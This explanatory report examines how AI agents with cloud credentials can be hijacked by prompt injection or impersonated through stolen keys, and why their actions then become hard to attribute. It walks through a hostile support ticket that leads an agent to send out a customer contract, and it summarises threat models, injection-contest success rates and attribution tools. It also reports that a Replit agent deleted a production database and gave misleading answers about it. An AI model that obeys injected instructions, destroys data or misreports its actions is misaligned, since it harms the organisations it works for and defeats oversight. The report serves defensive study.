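# Rogue agents: how a manipulated AI agent with privileged cloud access can become an untraceable actor

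## How AI agents get cloud access and what a log records

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions for tasks such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages or changing system settings. Someone sets a goal, and the agent plans and carries out the steps with little human intervention. Companies now let agents run parts of their cloud services, the storage and computing they rent over the internet from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). To do this, an agent needs credentials, either its own or a person's. An attacker who manipulates the agent or steals its credentials can then act under an identity that the cloud provider accepts as valid. The harmful actions look like ordinary authorised work in the records, and investigators may be unable to tell who or what caused them.

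The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions rather than just look things up.

### From the model's output to the cloud

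A language model only produces output. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer supplies a list of tools and the form each tool's inputs must take. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, which includes an identifier, the tool's name and the input values, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. A surrounding program, called the runtime, reads the request, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces another request or a final answer.

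Take a company that sells software to other businesses and has an operations agent to clear out old files and help with support tickets. The agent has one tool for reading tickets, one for reading and deleting files in the company's cloud storage, and one for sending files to customers. A single file read goes like this:

1. The model outputs a request to use the storage tool, with the name of a file as the input.
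2. The runtime turns the request into a call to the cloud provider's API (application programming interface, the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs) and attaches a credential.
3. The provider authenticates the call. It checks that the credential is genuine and finds the identity to which it belongs.
4. The provider authorises the call, which means checking that this identity has permission to read this file.
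5. The provider returns the file and, if logging is on for calls of that kind, adds an entry to its audit log, a record kept for later review of who did what to which resource and when.

The provider receives a credential and a command, but none of the conversation that led to them. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be separate, and that older access controls did not have to handle this much separation.

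An agent may also reach the cloud indirectly, through a tool. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), describes many tools as wrappers around existing APIs. Agents often reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and the wrapper may run on its own server. As of October 2025, MCP did not fully specify how that server should identify itself to the service behind it, so developers often built their own method. The cloud may therefore receive a credential that belongs to the tool server and does not identify the agent.

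### Identities, keys and permissions

Cloud providers give identities to software as well as to people. A service identity, also called a non-human identity, is an account or role that belongs to a program. A permission allows a particular action on a particular resource, such as deleting files in one storage area. A role is an identity with a set of permissions, and a program or person can take it on temporarily.

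A program proves its identity by presenting a credential. The older kind is a long-lived access key, which pairs a public identifier with a secret. AWS notes that its long-lived keys do not expire. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* (IAM is identity and access management), temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS refuses them. Each call made with a temporary credential must also include a session token, which AWS uses to validate the credential. The two kinds can be told apart in a log because the identifiers of long-lived AWS keys begin with AKIA and those of temporary ones begin with ASIA.

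Anyone who holds a plain long-lived key can use it. Surapani and colleagues write that the service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists configuration files, text notes and logs among the places where people leave keys and tokens unprotected. Temporary credentials shorten the time a thief has to use them, but they don't necessarily identify a single program. When AWS supplies temporary credentials to a rented machine, every application on that machine can use them.

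Service identities existed long before AI agents, and for most of that time the account name in a log was a fairly good guide to what had happened. A backup script with its own account does the same thing every night, so an investigator who finds the account in a log can read the script. An agent has no equivalent script to read, because it chooses its tools while it runs. What it reads at one step can also change what it does at the next, so two calls under the same role may be otherwise unrelated.

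### Why agents get broad access

Security engineers have a long-standing rule, least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Agents make the rule hard to apply. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". If nobody knows in advance which files the operations agent will need, the easiest option is to give it access to all of them.

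Convenience also leads organisations to give agents too much access. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes organisations that grant permissions too widely at the design stage. In one example, a calendar bot has access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. NIST observes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial project working. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit body for software security, warns that agents may also inherit more permissions than they need from a user's session or a service's token.

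Some agents have no identity of their own. Instead, people give an agent their password or run it on a laptop under their own user account. This makes tracing harder than an over-broad service identity does, because an agent's action under a person's credential is "indistinguishable, in every downstream log," from that person's own action, according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026). Credentials that name both the person and the agent are available as a remedy, but whoever sets up the agent has to choose them.

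The six agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An operations agent that can delete customer files already falls outside that advice, though it is a fairly ordinary thing for an organisation to want.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose one of the support tickets contains instructions for whoever processes it to fetch a certain customer's contract and send it to an outside address. The operations agent reads the ticket, reads the contract from storage and sends it. This happens without a leaked password or a software malfunction in the usual sense.

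The ticket is a prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions placed in content that an agent reads, such as an email, a ticket or a web page. Some writers call this form "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never deals with the AI system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it works by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name box on a website. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is supposed to process as one sequence, without that separation, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole sequence. Developers can lower the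 attack's success rate by marking the untrusted text and by training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the problem altogether.

He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. The phrase comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the case behind it. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held a billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for its debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it wasn't designed to check whose permission it was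 using.

*Proof-of-Continuity* also gives a formal definition. Take a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), which is a right r over an object o, and let Priv(X) be the set of privileges that X holds. There is a confused deputy when four conditions hold together:

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
- U sends a request to D;
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

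In the running example, U is the ticket's author, D is the operations agent, o is the contract and r is the right to read it. The fit is close, but the ticket's author may not know that an agent exists, and the "request" is a paragraph in a document that the agent had good reason to open. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and that its authority may come through several people and programs, neither of which was true of the compiler.

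The fourth condition is the hardest for an investigator to establish, because "as a consequence of" is a causal claim and the provider's record of the file read contains nothing about causes. The first two conditions concern permissions, which anyone with access to the settings can look up. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of an attack depends on the authority the agent holds at the time, so a crude malicious ticket can do more harm than a clever one if the agent reading it has more authority.

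### Hijacked agents and stolen identities

The operations agent in this story is a hijacked agent, which follows an attacker's instructions while still running under its legitimate identity. An attacker could instead use a stolen agent identity, getting the same contract without involving the agent by obtaining its key and calling the storage API directly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the two as separate threats. In the first, the attacker uses injected content to turn an agent with legitimate authority to the attacker's goal. In the second, the attacker takes a credential and replays it "from a different context". The Australian-led guidance attributes theft to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly.

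Hijacking an agent and stealing a key leave different evidence. After a hijacking, the company's own records of the agent's work, if it keeps any, should contain the ticket, the request to read the contract and the request to send it. After a theft, those records contain nothing about the call, since no agent made it, and the best clue may be an unfamiliar network address. Cancelling the key shuts out a thief but does little about a hijacking, because the agent will get a fresh key and may read the same ticket again. The two attacks can overlap in practice. *Delegation Without Trust* lists the agent itself among the places from which an attacker may take a credential.

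### One log entry and four questions

A minimal entry for the reading of the contract might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:09 |
| Identity | role "ops-agent" |
| Credential | temporary key, identifier ending 7QXA |
| Action | read file |
| Resource | customer-files/contract-0381 |
| Network address | 10.0.4.17 (internal) |
| Result | allowed |

The log entry is accurate, and it would look the same if an engineer had asked for the contract. The agent sent the file with a different tool, so that action would appear in a different log, if it was recorded at all. Reading a customer's contract and sending a file to someone outside the organization are both part of the agent's job, so neither entry would necessarily raise an alarm. The six agencies describe the general result as audit logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection".

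To trace the action, an investigator has to answer four attribution questions:

- Which credential acted?
- Which agent run used it?
- Which principal authorised the action, a principal being the person or organisation on whose authority it is taken?
- Which input caused it?

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues divides the subject in much the same way, with separate areas of work for identifying agents, linking an agent to the user it acts for, logging its actions, and tracking its prompts and data sources. The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of public comments and invites more on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) for AI.

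The entry shows that the credential was a temporary key for the role "ops-agent", with an identifier that investigators can look up.

The log entry does not identify the run, meaning a single execution of the agent from start to finish. The company may have had twenty runs going at 02:14 under the same role, and other programs on the same machine could have used the same credentials. It is also possible that no run was involved and a thief used the key. The internal address makes that less likely but does not rule out an intruder who was already on the machine.

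Suppose the company keeps better records than most and can match the log entry to one run, which an engineer scheduled with the instruction "triage these tickets". It would still be hard to tell whether the engineer authorised the agent to read contract 0381. Surapani and colleagues use the same instruction to illustrate the problem. It states a goal but doesn't list permitted files or recipients, so no one can check a call against it. Authorisation becomes harder to establish as the delegation chain grows. This chain is the sequence of people, agents and tools through which authority passes before an action. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. The agent encounters hostile text in a message and hands the job to a second agent for finance without passing on the read-only restriction. The second agent then makes a change with a valid credential.

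The investigator may also know the engineer's name and exact instruction, but the agent had read forty tickets, the developer's standing instructions and the results of earlier tool calls during the run. A full transcript shows all of that text in order, but not which part influenced the model. Sometimes a person can spot the hostile ticket at a glance. If not, the investigator might want to run the agent again without a suspect ticket, but the agencies' guidance warns that an agent can act differently even when the prompts appear identical. Once the ticket is found, the investigator must still identify who wrote it, and the only lead may be a throwaway email address.

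*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a richer log entry for work that one agent hands to another. The entry would record identifiers for the whole workflow and the calling task, the verified identities of both agents, and the permissions used. Those fields would identify the run and much of the delegation chain. The entry has no field for the human at the start of the chain or for the text that the agents had read.

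Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that cannot be linked to a task a human authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they pass every formal check. They argue this without measuring it, but the entry above is one example that supports them. The storage service answered that call, though it would normally refuse one with no credential. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses almost the same phrase, "agent attribution gap", for a different problem, which arises when the victim and the agent's operator are strangers. The victim has the accounts and network traffic, the model's supplier has the session logs, and neither can efficiently match the two. The paper adds that human attackers create the same problem. The company with the operations agent is better placed, since it owns the agent, the tickets and the storage.

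## Threat models: when a compromised agent cannot be held to account

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system and who might cause it. Security teams use one to choose their defences, ideally before the system is built. OWASP has published a general threat model for AI agents, and so has the group of six agencies led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Surapani and colleagues include one in their review. All three cover harmful actions that investigators can't trace to anyone, but divide the problem differently.

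### OWASP's threat categories

Version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide, from December 2025, lists 17 threats. T8, "Repudiation and Untraceability", is the closest to this report's subject. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. OWASP applies the category to agent actions that nobody can trace or account for because of poor logging or opaque decision-making.

Those are different faults. A company can pay for more logging, but even a full log doesn't explain the model's choices. OWASP's three examples all involve bad records, so none covers a complete log that still leaves the cause in doubt. In the first, an attacker tampers with a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are incomplete or missing. In the second, an attacker gets a security agent to act while leaving few log entries. The third has no attacker. A company in a regulated industry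 has faulty logging and can't show whether its AI followed the rules.

OWASP's T9 covers attackers who pose as an agent or a user. It includes the theft of an identity that an organisation has formally assigned to an agent, for example through Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. In OWASP's example, an attacker finds a long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and acts as the agent across several company services until somebody revokes or replaces the token. The attacker calls those services directly, which bypasses the agent's conversational interface and guardrails.

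The same category includes an example in which hostile text leads an agent to send malicious emails in a real user's name. The agent has been hijacked, but no credential has left the company. OWASP puts most hijacking under tool misuse and goal manipulation, so its categories don't correspond neatly to the evidence an investigator would look for.

T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", concerns malicious or compromised agents working among agents that trust them. In one example, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges, whose partial approvals let the transaction avoid a manual check. In another, a compromised agent spreads malicious logic to other agents through its outputs. The agent in the final log entry may then be several steps away from the one the attacker first reached. OWASP also notes that cryptographic attestation, a way of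 proving that software is unaltered, does not yet exist for language models. A valid credential therefore does not prove that the agent using it is uncompromised.

### Leaked authority and the word "rogue"

OWASP published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in the same month. Its third entry, ASI03, is "Identity and Privilege Abuse", in which an agent ends up with more authority than it should have. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by the list's co-lead, gives an example. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, where a company keeps its source code. During a handoff, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. GitHub's log would presumably show the coding assistant's token, so an investigator would start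 with the wrong agent.

The tenth entry, ASI10 "Rogue Agents", is broader than T13. Sotiropoulos applies it to an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and turns into an insider threat. A misaligned agent pursues something its operator did not intend, which can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* similarly describes agents "drifting or being compromised". The standard example is an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe such behaviour as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

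Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 1* uses an older scheme that avoids some of the confusion by separating malicious, accidental and subverted systems. Attackers install a malicious system on someone else's computer, where it works as designed. Human error and technical limitations produce accidental ones.

An investigator can't tell at the start whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the agent deleted the database through its own error. If an attacker hijacked it, the investigator can look for the hostile text and perhaps its author. A search will find nothing if the agent made an error, but also if the company failed to keep the text.

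### Two scenarios from the cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026 the six agencies issued guidance that sorts the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It gives an invented scenario for each.

In the privilege scenario, a procurement agent handles purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent doing procurement work, which delays detection.

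An investigator could see at once which credential was used. The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges and exploits them by issuing crafted requests, but they don't specify whether the attacker uses the agent's credential directly or has the compromised tool pass hostile text to the agent. In the first case, none of the agent's runs will match the payments. In the second, a run will match and should contain the hostile text. In both cases, somebody approved the agent's access at launch but no principal approved these payments, even though they look intentional in the log.

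In the behaviour scenario, an update agent installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system on company devices. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch everywhere and, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The insider is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs no matter who asks.

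Firewall logs record network connections, so deleting them may destroy evidence of what the insider did on the network earlier. It doesn't necessarily hide who asked for the deletion, because the instruction came from an employee, presumably one with a user account. If the company stores each prompt with its sender's name, in a place where the agent can't write, it can identify that employee. Without that record, the company knows only that the update agent deleted some files during maintenance.

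Tracing can fail even without an attacker. In the agencies' accountability scenario, several agents jointly approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Each agent handled only a limited part of the task and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to find the component or design choice that caused the error.

### The conditions that make tracing fail

Six conditions recur in these examples. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent, and the agent needs enough access to do harm. The other four concern identity and records and prevent investigators from working out what happened. The case of the operations agent that sent out contract 0381 after reading a hostile support ticket shows what changes when a company removes each condition.

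1. Untrusted input reaches the agent. If the operations agent read only instructions from named employees, every text in a run would have a known author, and the investigator would have far fewer candidates for the input that caused the action. The agent would also be useless for support tickets, and an insider could still misuse it.

2. The agent has standing privileges, which are permissions it holds whether or not its current task needs them. Suppose someone had to approve access to each customer's files for each task. Either the attempt to read contract 0381 would fail or there would be an approval with a name on it, which would answer the question about the principal.

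3. Agents share an identity or inherit one from a person or another agent. NIST warns that shared credentials create accountability gaps, whether humans or agents share them. A log can show which credential acted even when twenty programs hold it, but that is not much use. If each agent has its own identity, the credential points to one agent, and if each run has its own credential, it points to one run.

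4. The company keeps no records of runs and inputs. With good records, the investigator can match the file read to a run and see every text the agent had received by then. This answers the question about the run and narrows the search for the input. If no run matches, a stolen key becomes the likelier explanation.

5. The agent can alter its own logs. Preventing this adds no new information, but it lets the investigator rely on the entries that exist, including the basic one that shows which credential acted. If the agent can delete entries, a missing run could mean either a stolen key or a deleted record.

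6. Nobody records delegation. If every handoff left a record of who passed what authority to whom, the investigator could follow the chain from the file read back to the engineer who scheduled the work. The question about the principal would then have an answer, within limits. Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature on a handoff proves that the holder of a key delegated authority, and doesn't prove that a human intended the particular result.

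An attacker doesn't need all six. Broad privileges and one hostile text are enough to do harm, and one shared key can prevent investigators from identifying who acted, even when the logs are otherwise good.

The last few items also overlap less than they seem to. Surapani and colleagues draw two graphs of an agent system, one showing how authority passes between principals and the other showing where information comes from and where it can go. Delegation records supply the first graph and input records the second. A hostile ticket enters as information and leads the agent to use its authority, so an investigator needs both kinds of record to explain the theft of the contract.

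### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues explain the attribution gap, in which authenticated calls have no link to a task a human authorised, by comparing agents with a conventional application. In a conventional application, a log entry belongs to a session, and the session belongs to the user who logged in. When several agents handle a request, each may have a valid identity, but the link between the final call and the original request can still be lost.

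They trace this to three problems. Investigators have to match events from agents running at the same time, sometimes in different organisations and with different log formats. The human's task and its approved limits have to reach the final call, but the agents in between may summarise or discard them. The intermediate logs also have to survive and stay consistent and searchable for as long as an investigation might need them.

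Harmless activity can also fall into the gap. An employee might set up an automation with a borrowed key and never register it, creating what Surapani and colleagues call a shadow agent. The services it uses may receive only a generic key with its calls.

If an action counts as untraceable only when it has no link to a human-authorised task, a hijacked agent's call can fall outside the definition. Suppose the company's records tie the reading of contract 0381 to the engineer's instruction to triage the tickets. The call then has such a link, although the engineer never wanted anyone to read that contract. The review's threat model has a stricter test. It defines an "audit failure" as an action that nobody can trace back to all four of a human sponsor, a policy, a scope and a decision. The contract theft meets that description if the engineer never set a scope. The stricter test is better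 in practice because a link to some task is fairly easy to produce and is weak evidence of permission.

*OWASP ASI03*, a glossary entry from the security vendor PointGuard AI, uses "attribution gap" differently, applying it to any agent that lacks a distinct, governed identity.

### Three meanings of "untraceable"

People may call an action untraceable because no record of it exists, because the record points to the wrong actor, or because the record is correct but the cause is unknown.

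Missing records come closest to making an agent literally untraceable. OWASP's tampered financial system and the deleted firewall logs are both examples. Evidence may still survive elsewhere. A bank that receives a fraudulent payment has its own record of it, even if the sender's is altered or deleted.

A record that points to the wrong actor can do more damage than a missing one, since the investigator gets an answer and may stop looking. Such misattribution can happen when an agent runs under an employee's account, when a token leaks from one agent to another, or when a thief uses an agent's key. OWASP includes a case in which the attacker acts under another user's identity so that the user takes the blame. Investigators can still find the real actor, but they need evidence from outside the log, such as an unfamiliar network address, and a reason to look for it.

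If the log correctly identifies the agent and the run, and only the cause is unknown, the company still knows which agent to stop, which files to check and which customers to tell. But it doesn't know whether an attacker, a careless instruction or the model's own error caused the action, so it might restart the agent with the hostile ticket still in the queue. Fuller logs help when records are missing, and separate identities help when the log points to the wrong actor, but neither is certain to explain why a model chose one action over another.

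"Untraceable" is therefore too strong for many of these cases. An agent's actions become hard to attribute under certain conditions, most of which the company running the agent has chosen.

### Whether the problem is new

One could object that the whole subject is ordinary mismanagement of machine credentials under a new name. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* comes close to arguing this. The article discusses the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test. It concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion once the models could run code there, and that "the AI angle doesn't change the fix", which is least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. But it accepts that the speed and autonomy were new.

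Several sources support the objection. Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem* cites OWASP's 2025 list of non-human identity risks, which already included leaked secrets, excessive privileges, long-lived credentials and accounts that nobody closed. The six agencies advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Even Surapani and colleagues, who propose an architecture for authorising agents, write that "no individual principle here is new". Of the six conditions above, standing privileges, shared identities, missing records and alterable logs are familiar problems even in systems without language models.

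The reply is that an agent, unlike a backup script, chooses its actions while it runs, and text it reads can redirect it. Resilient Cyber agrees that the old risks carry over, but says existing frameworks for non-human identities were not built for unpredictable behaviour or for authority that passes through several agents.

The objection is stronger for stolen identities than for hijacking. A thief with an agent's key is in much the same position as a thief with a backup script's key, and the same precautions apply to both. But even with its own identity and a credential that lasts five minutes, the operations agent would read the hostile ticket and send the contract, because reading contracts and sending files are part of its job. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but permissions narrow enough to prevent it entirely would make the agent useless. The Hugging Face case doesn't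 settle the question, because it depended largely on exposed credentials and no outside attacker was redirecting the models.

### How often it happens

Threat models describe how an attack could work but not how often it happens, which seriously limits their use in deciding how much to spend on defences. The agencies' scenarios are invented and include no estimate of how many organisations run a procurement agent with that kind of access. Threat models also can't establish how often hostile text redirects an agent, which has to be measured in experiments.

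The Top 10 rests mainly on expert judgement. OWASP's (2025) press release credits input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. In it, an OWASP board member mentions "real incidents" across industry, but the release gives no count. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident or a demonstrated exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI03, the identity entry. Leaked credentials are common, so the omission probably reflects the choice of examples more than a lack of cases.

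Better counting would not fully solve the problem, because an organisation that blames an employee for something its agent did will report an employee incident, or nothing. Keren Katz, another co-lead of the Top 10, says in the same press release that companies are often exposed to attacks on agents "without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Reported incidents therefore likely understate the number of cases in which attribution failed. There is also a bias in the other direction, because some contributors to the list, including Katz's employer Tenable, sell security products and have a commercial reason to treat the threat as urgent.

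## Experiments on hijacking agents and finding the cause

In controlled experiments, researchers have tested how often agents follow hostile text in the material they read and whether an investigator can find that text afterwards.

### How often agents follow injected instructions

In the usual test, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and simulated tools, plant a hostile instruction in something the agent will read, and check whether it follows that instruction. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, pairs each user task with an injection task, such as forwarding the user's unread email to an outsider.

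Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks reveals little about how it would handle new ones. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute found that attacks its testers wrote for a particular model succeeded far more often on AgentDojo tasks than the benchmark's own attacks did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. The study included a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo tasks. An attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have had less reason to suspect anything.

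Two much larger public competitions followed the same approach, with cash prizes and live feedback that let participants refine an attack after each failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, covers a contest held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one on the same platform.

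| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed | direct and indirect | indirect only |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the 2025 contest, indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the participant typed to the agent. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, indirect injection succeeded in 36.8% of sessions. A session evidently held several attempts, because only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

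The later competition covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The participant controlled part of one email, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final reply with no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-calling agents, the type closest to the operations agent that sent out contract 0381, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents.

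Those figures understate how often agents carried out the harmful action, since they leave out most cases where the reply revealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also satisfied the judges in roughly half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply satisfied the judges in about a quarter of the attempts where it carried out the action. A user who reads only the agent's reply would therefore miss many hijackings. The record of tool calls would show them, but Dziemian and colleagues note that these records are often too long and complex for people to check.

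The two contests used different scenarios and defined attempts and successes differently, so the fall from 27.1% to single figures doesn't show progress. Running the same attacks on an old and a new model is a fairer comparison. When Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison still favours the newer model somewhat, because participants had written some of the attacks against the older one. All the models in both contests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe the best models of late 2026.

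### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one ticket. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The lowest and highest rates from the later competition give these results:

| Attempts | p = 0.5% | p = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% |
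| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

At the lower rate, an attacker would pass even odds on the 139th attempt. At the higher one it would take eight.

The formula assumes that knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Neither assumption is quite true. An attacker who learns from failures should do better than the figures in the table, and one who sends the same ticket a thousand times may do much worse if the model rejects it for the same reason each time. In the competition, though, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts, so the average success rate held fairly steady.

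Success rates also varied widely between scenarios, which the average doesn't show. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If the other 24 were immune and participants had spread their attempts evenly, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would have about a 35% chance of succeeding, well below 99.3%. But participants made only a few hundred attempts per scenario on that model, too few to prove immunity, so the real figure probably lies between the two.

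For a real company, nobody knows n, the number of hostile tickets that arrive in a year, and a competition can't measure it. p is also uncertain outside the laboratory. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while an outsider writing to a support desk would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Real attackers may get several turns, which the contest didn't test, and could have far more to gain than a share of its $40,000 prize fund. The contest also measured whether the agent attempted the harmful action, which a company's permissions or approval steps might still have blocked.

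### Finding the text behind an output

Unlike researchers who planted the hostile text themselves, an investigator has to find it using only the transcript. *AgentSentry* (2026) found that in the AgentDojo attacks it examined, injected instructions mostly took effect immediately after the agent received the contaminated tool result. In a smaller group, they took effect later, usually within one or two turns. The last thing an agent read before it did something odd is therefore a good place to look first. But if one tool call returned forty tickets, the investigator still has to work out which of them contained the instructions.

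One way to find the cause is to ask the model which passage it relied on, but an attacker can include text that misleads the model. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with GPT-4o on one set of documents. The model identified 60% of the hostile passages, but only 36% when they contained misleading text.

The alternative is to change the input and see what happens. Let I be the instruction, T the full set of passages, O the output and p(O | I, T) the probability that the model produces O from them. The simplest score for a passage Tᵢ is the drop in that probability when the investigator removes it:

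sᵢ = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without Tᵢ)

This works when there is one hostile ticket. If there are two and either is enough, removing one changes almost nothing, so both appear harmless. Showing the model each ticket alone solves that problem but fails when two tickets work only in combination. Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle both cases by averaging a passage's effect over many combinations of the other passages. Computing them on long documents took over an hour for a single output.

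TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups. With forty tickets and a limit of five suspects, it would begin with ten groups of four and measure how much each group contributes to the output. It would keep the five that contribute most, split each in half, and repeat until five single tickets remained. It scores each group with several of the methods above and takes the highest result.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, uses the model's attention weights instead. These are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each input token affects each output token. AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging the weights of its five highest-weighted tokens, because the rest are mostly noise. Several hostile passages can divide the attention among themselves, so that none stands out. To counter this, AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random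 samples, each with 40% of the passages, and adds up the scores.

Both papers used the same test. The researchers took documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, inserted in five random places an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and divided the text into 100-word passages. Each method had to select five passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that were hostile, and recall is the share of hostile passages that the method selected.

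| Documents | TracLLM: precision, recall, time | AttnTrace: precision, recall, time |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.94, 0.77, 404 s | 0.99, 0.81, 22 s |
| Stories | 0.96, 0.84, 645 s | 0.96, 0.85, 44 s |
| Meeting transcripts | 0.98, 0.77, 359 s | 0.99, 0.78, 19 s |

The recall figures understate how well the method works. An inserted instruction often straddles two passages, so more than five passages contain hostile text, and a method that lists only five can't find them all. The precision figures are probably too high, since a real attacker might insert the text only once. When TracLLM was tested with a single insertion, recall rose to 0.93 and precision fell to 0.24. An investigator would usually have the right passage on a list of five, along with about four harmless ones, which is still much better than rereading 18,000 words.

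The test was also easier than most investigations because the hostile text contained the wrong answer word for word. An investigator could have found it with an ordinary text search. A ticket that leads an agent to open a contract may share much less text with the resulting tool call.

Both methods also need more access to a model than many customers have. Suppliers of closed models don't release attention weights, so AttnTrace runs the same text and output through a small open model and uses that model's weights instead. For outputs from GPT-5, removing the five passages identified this way cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

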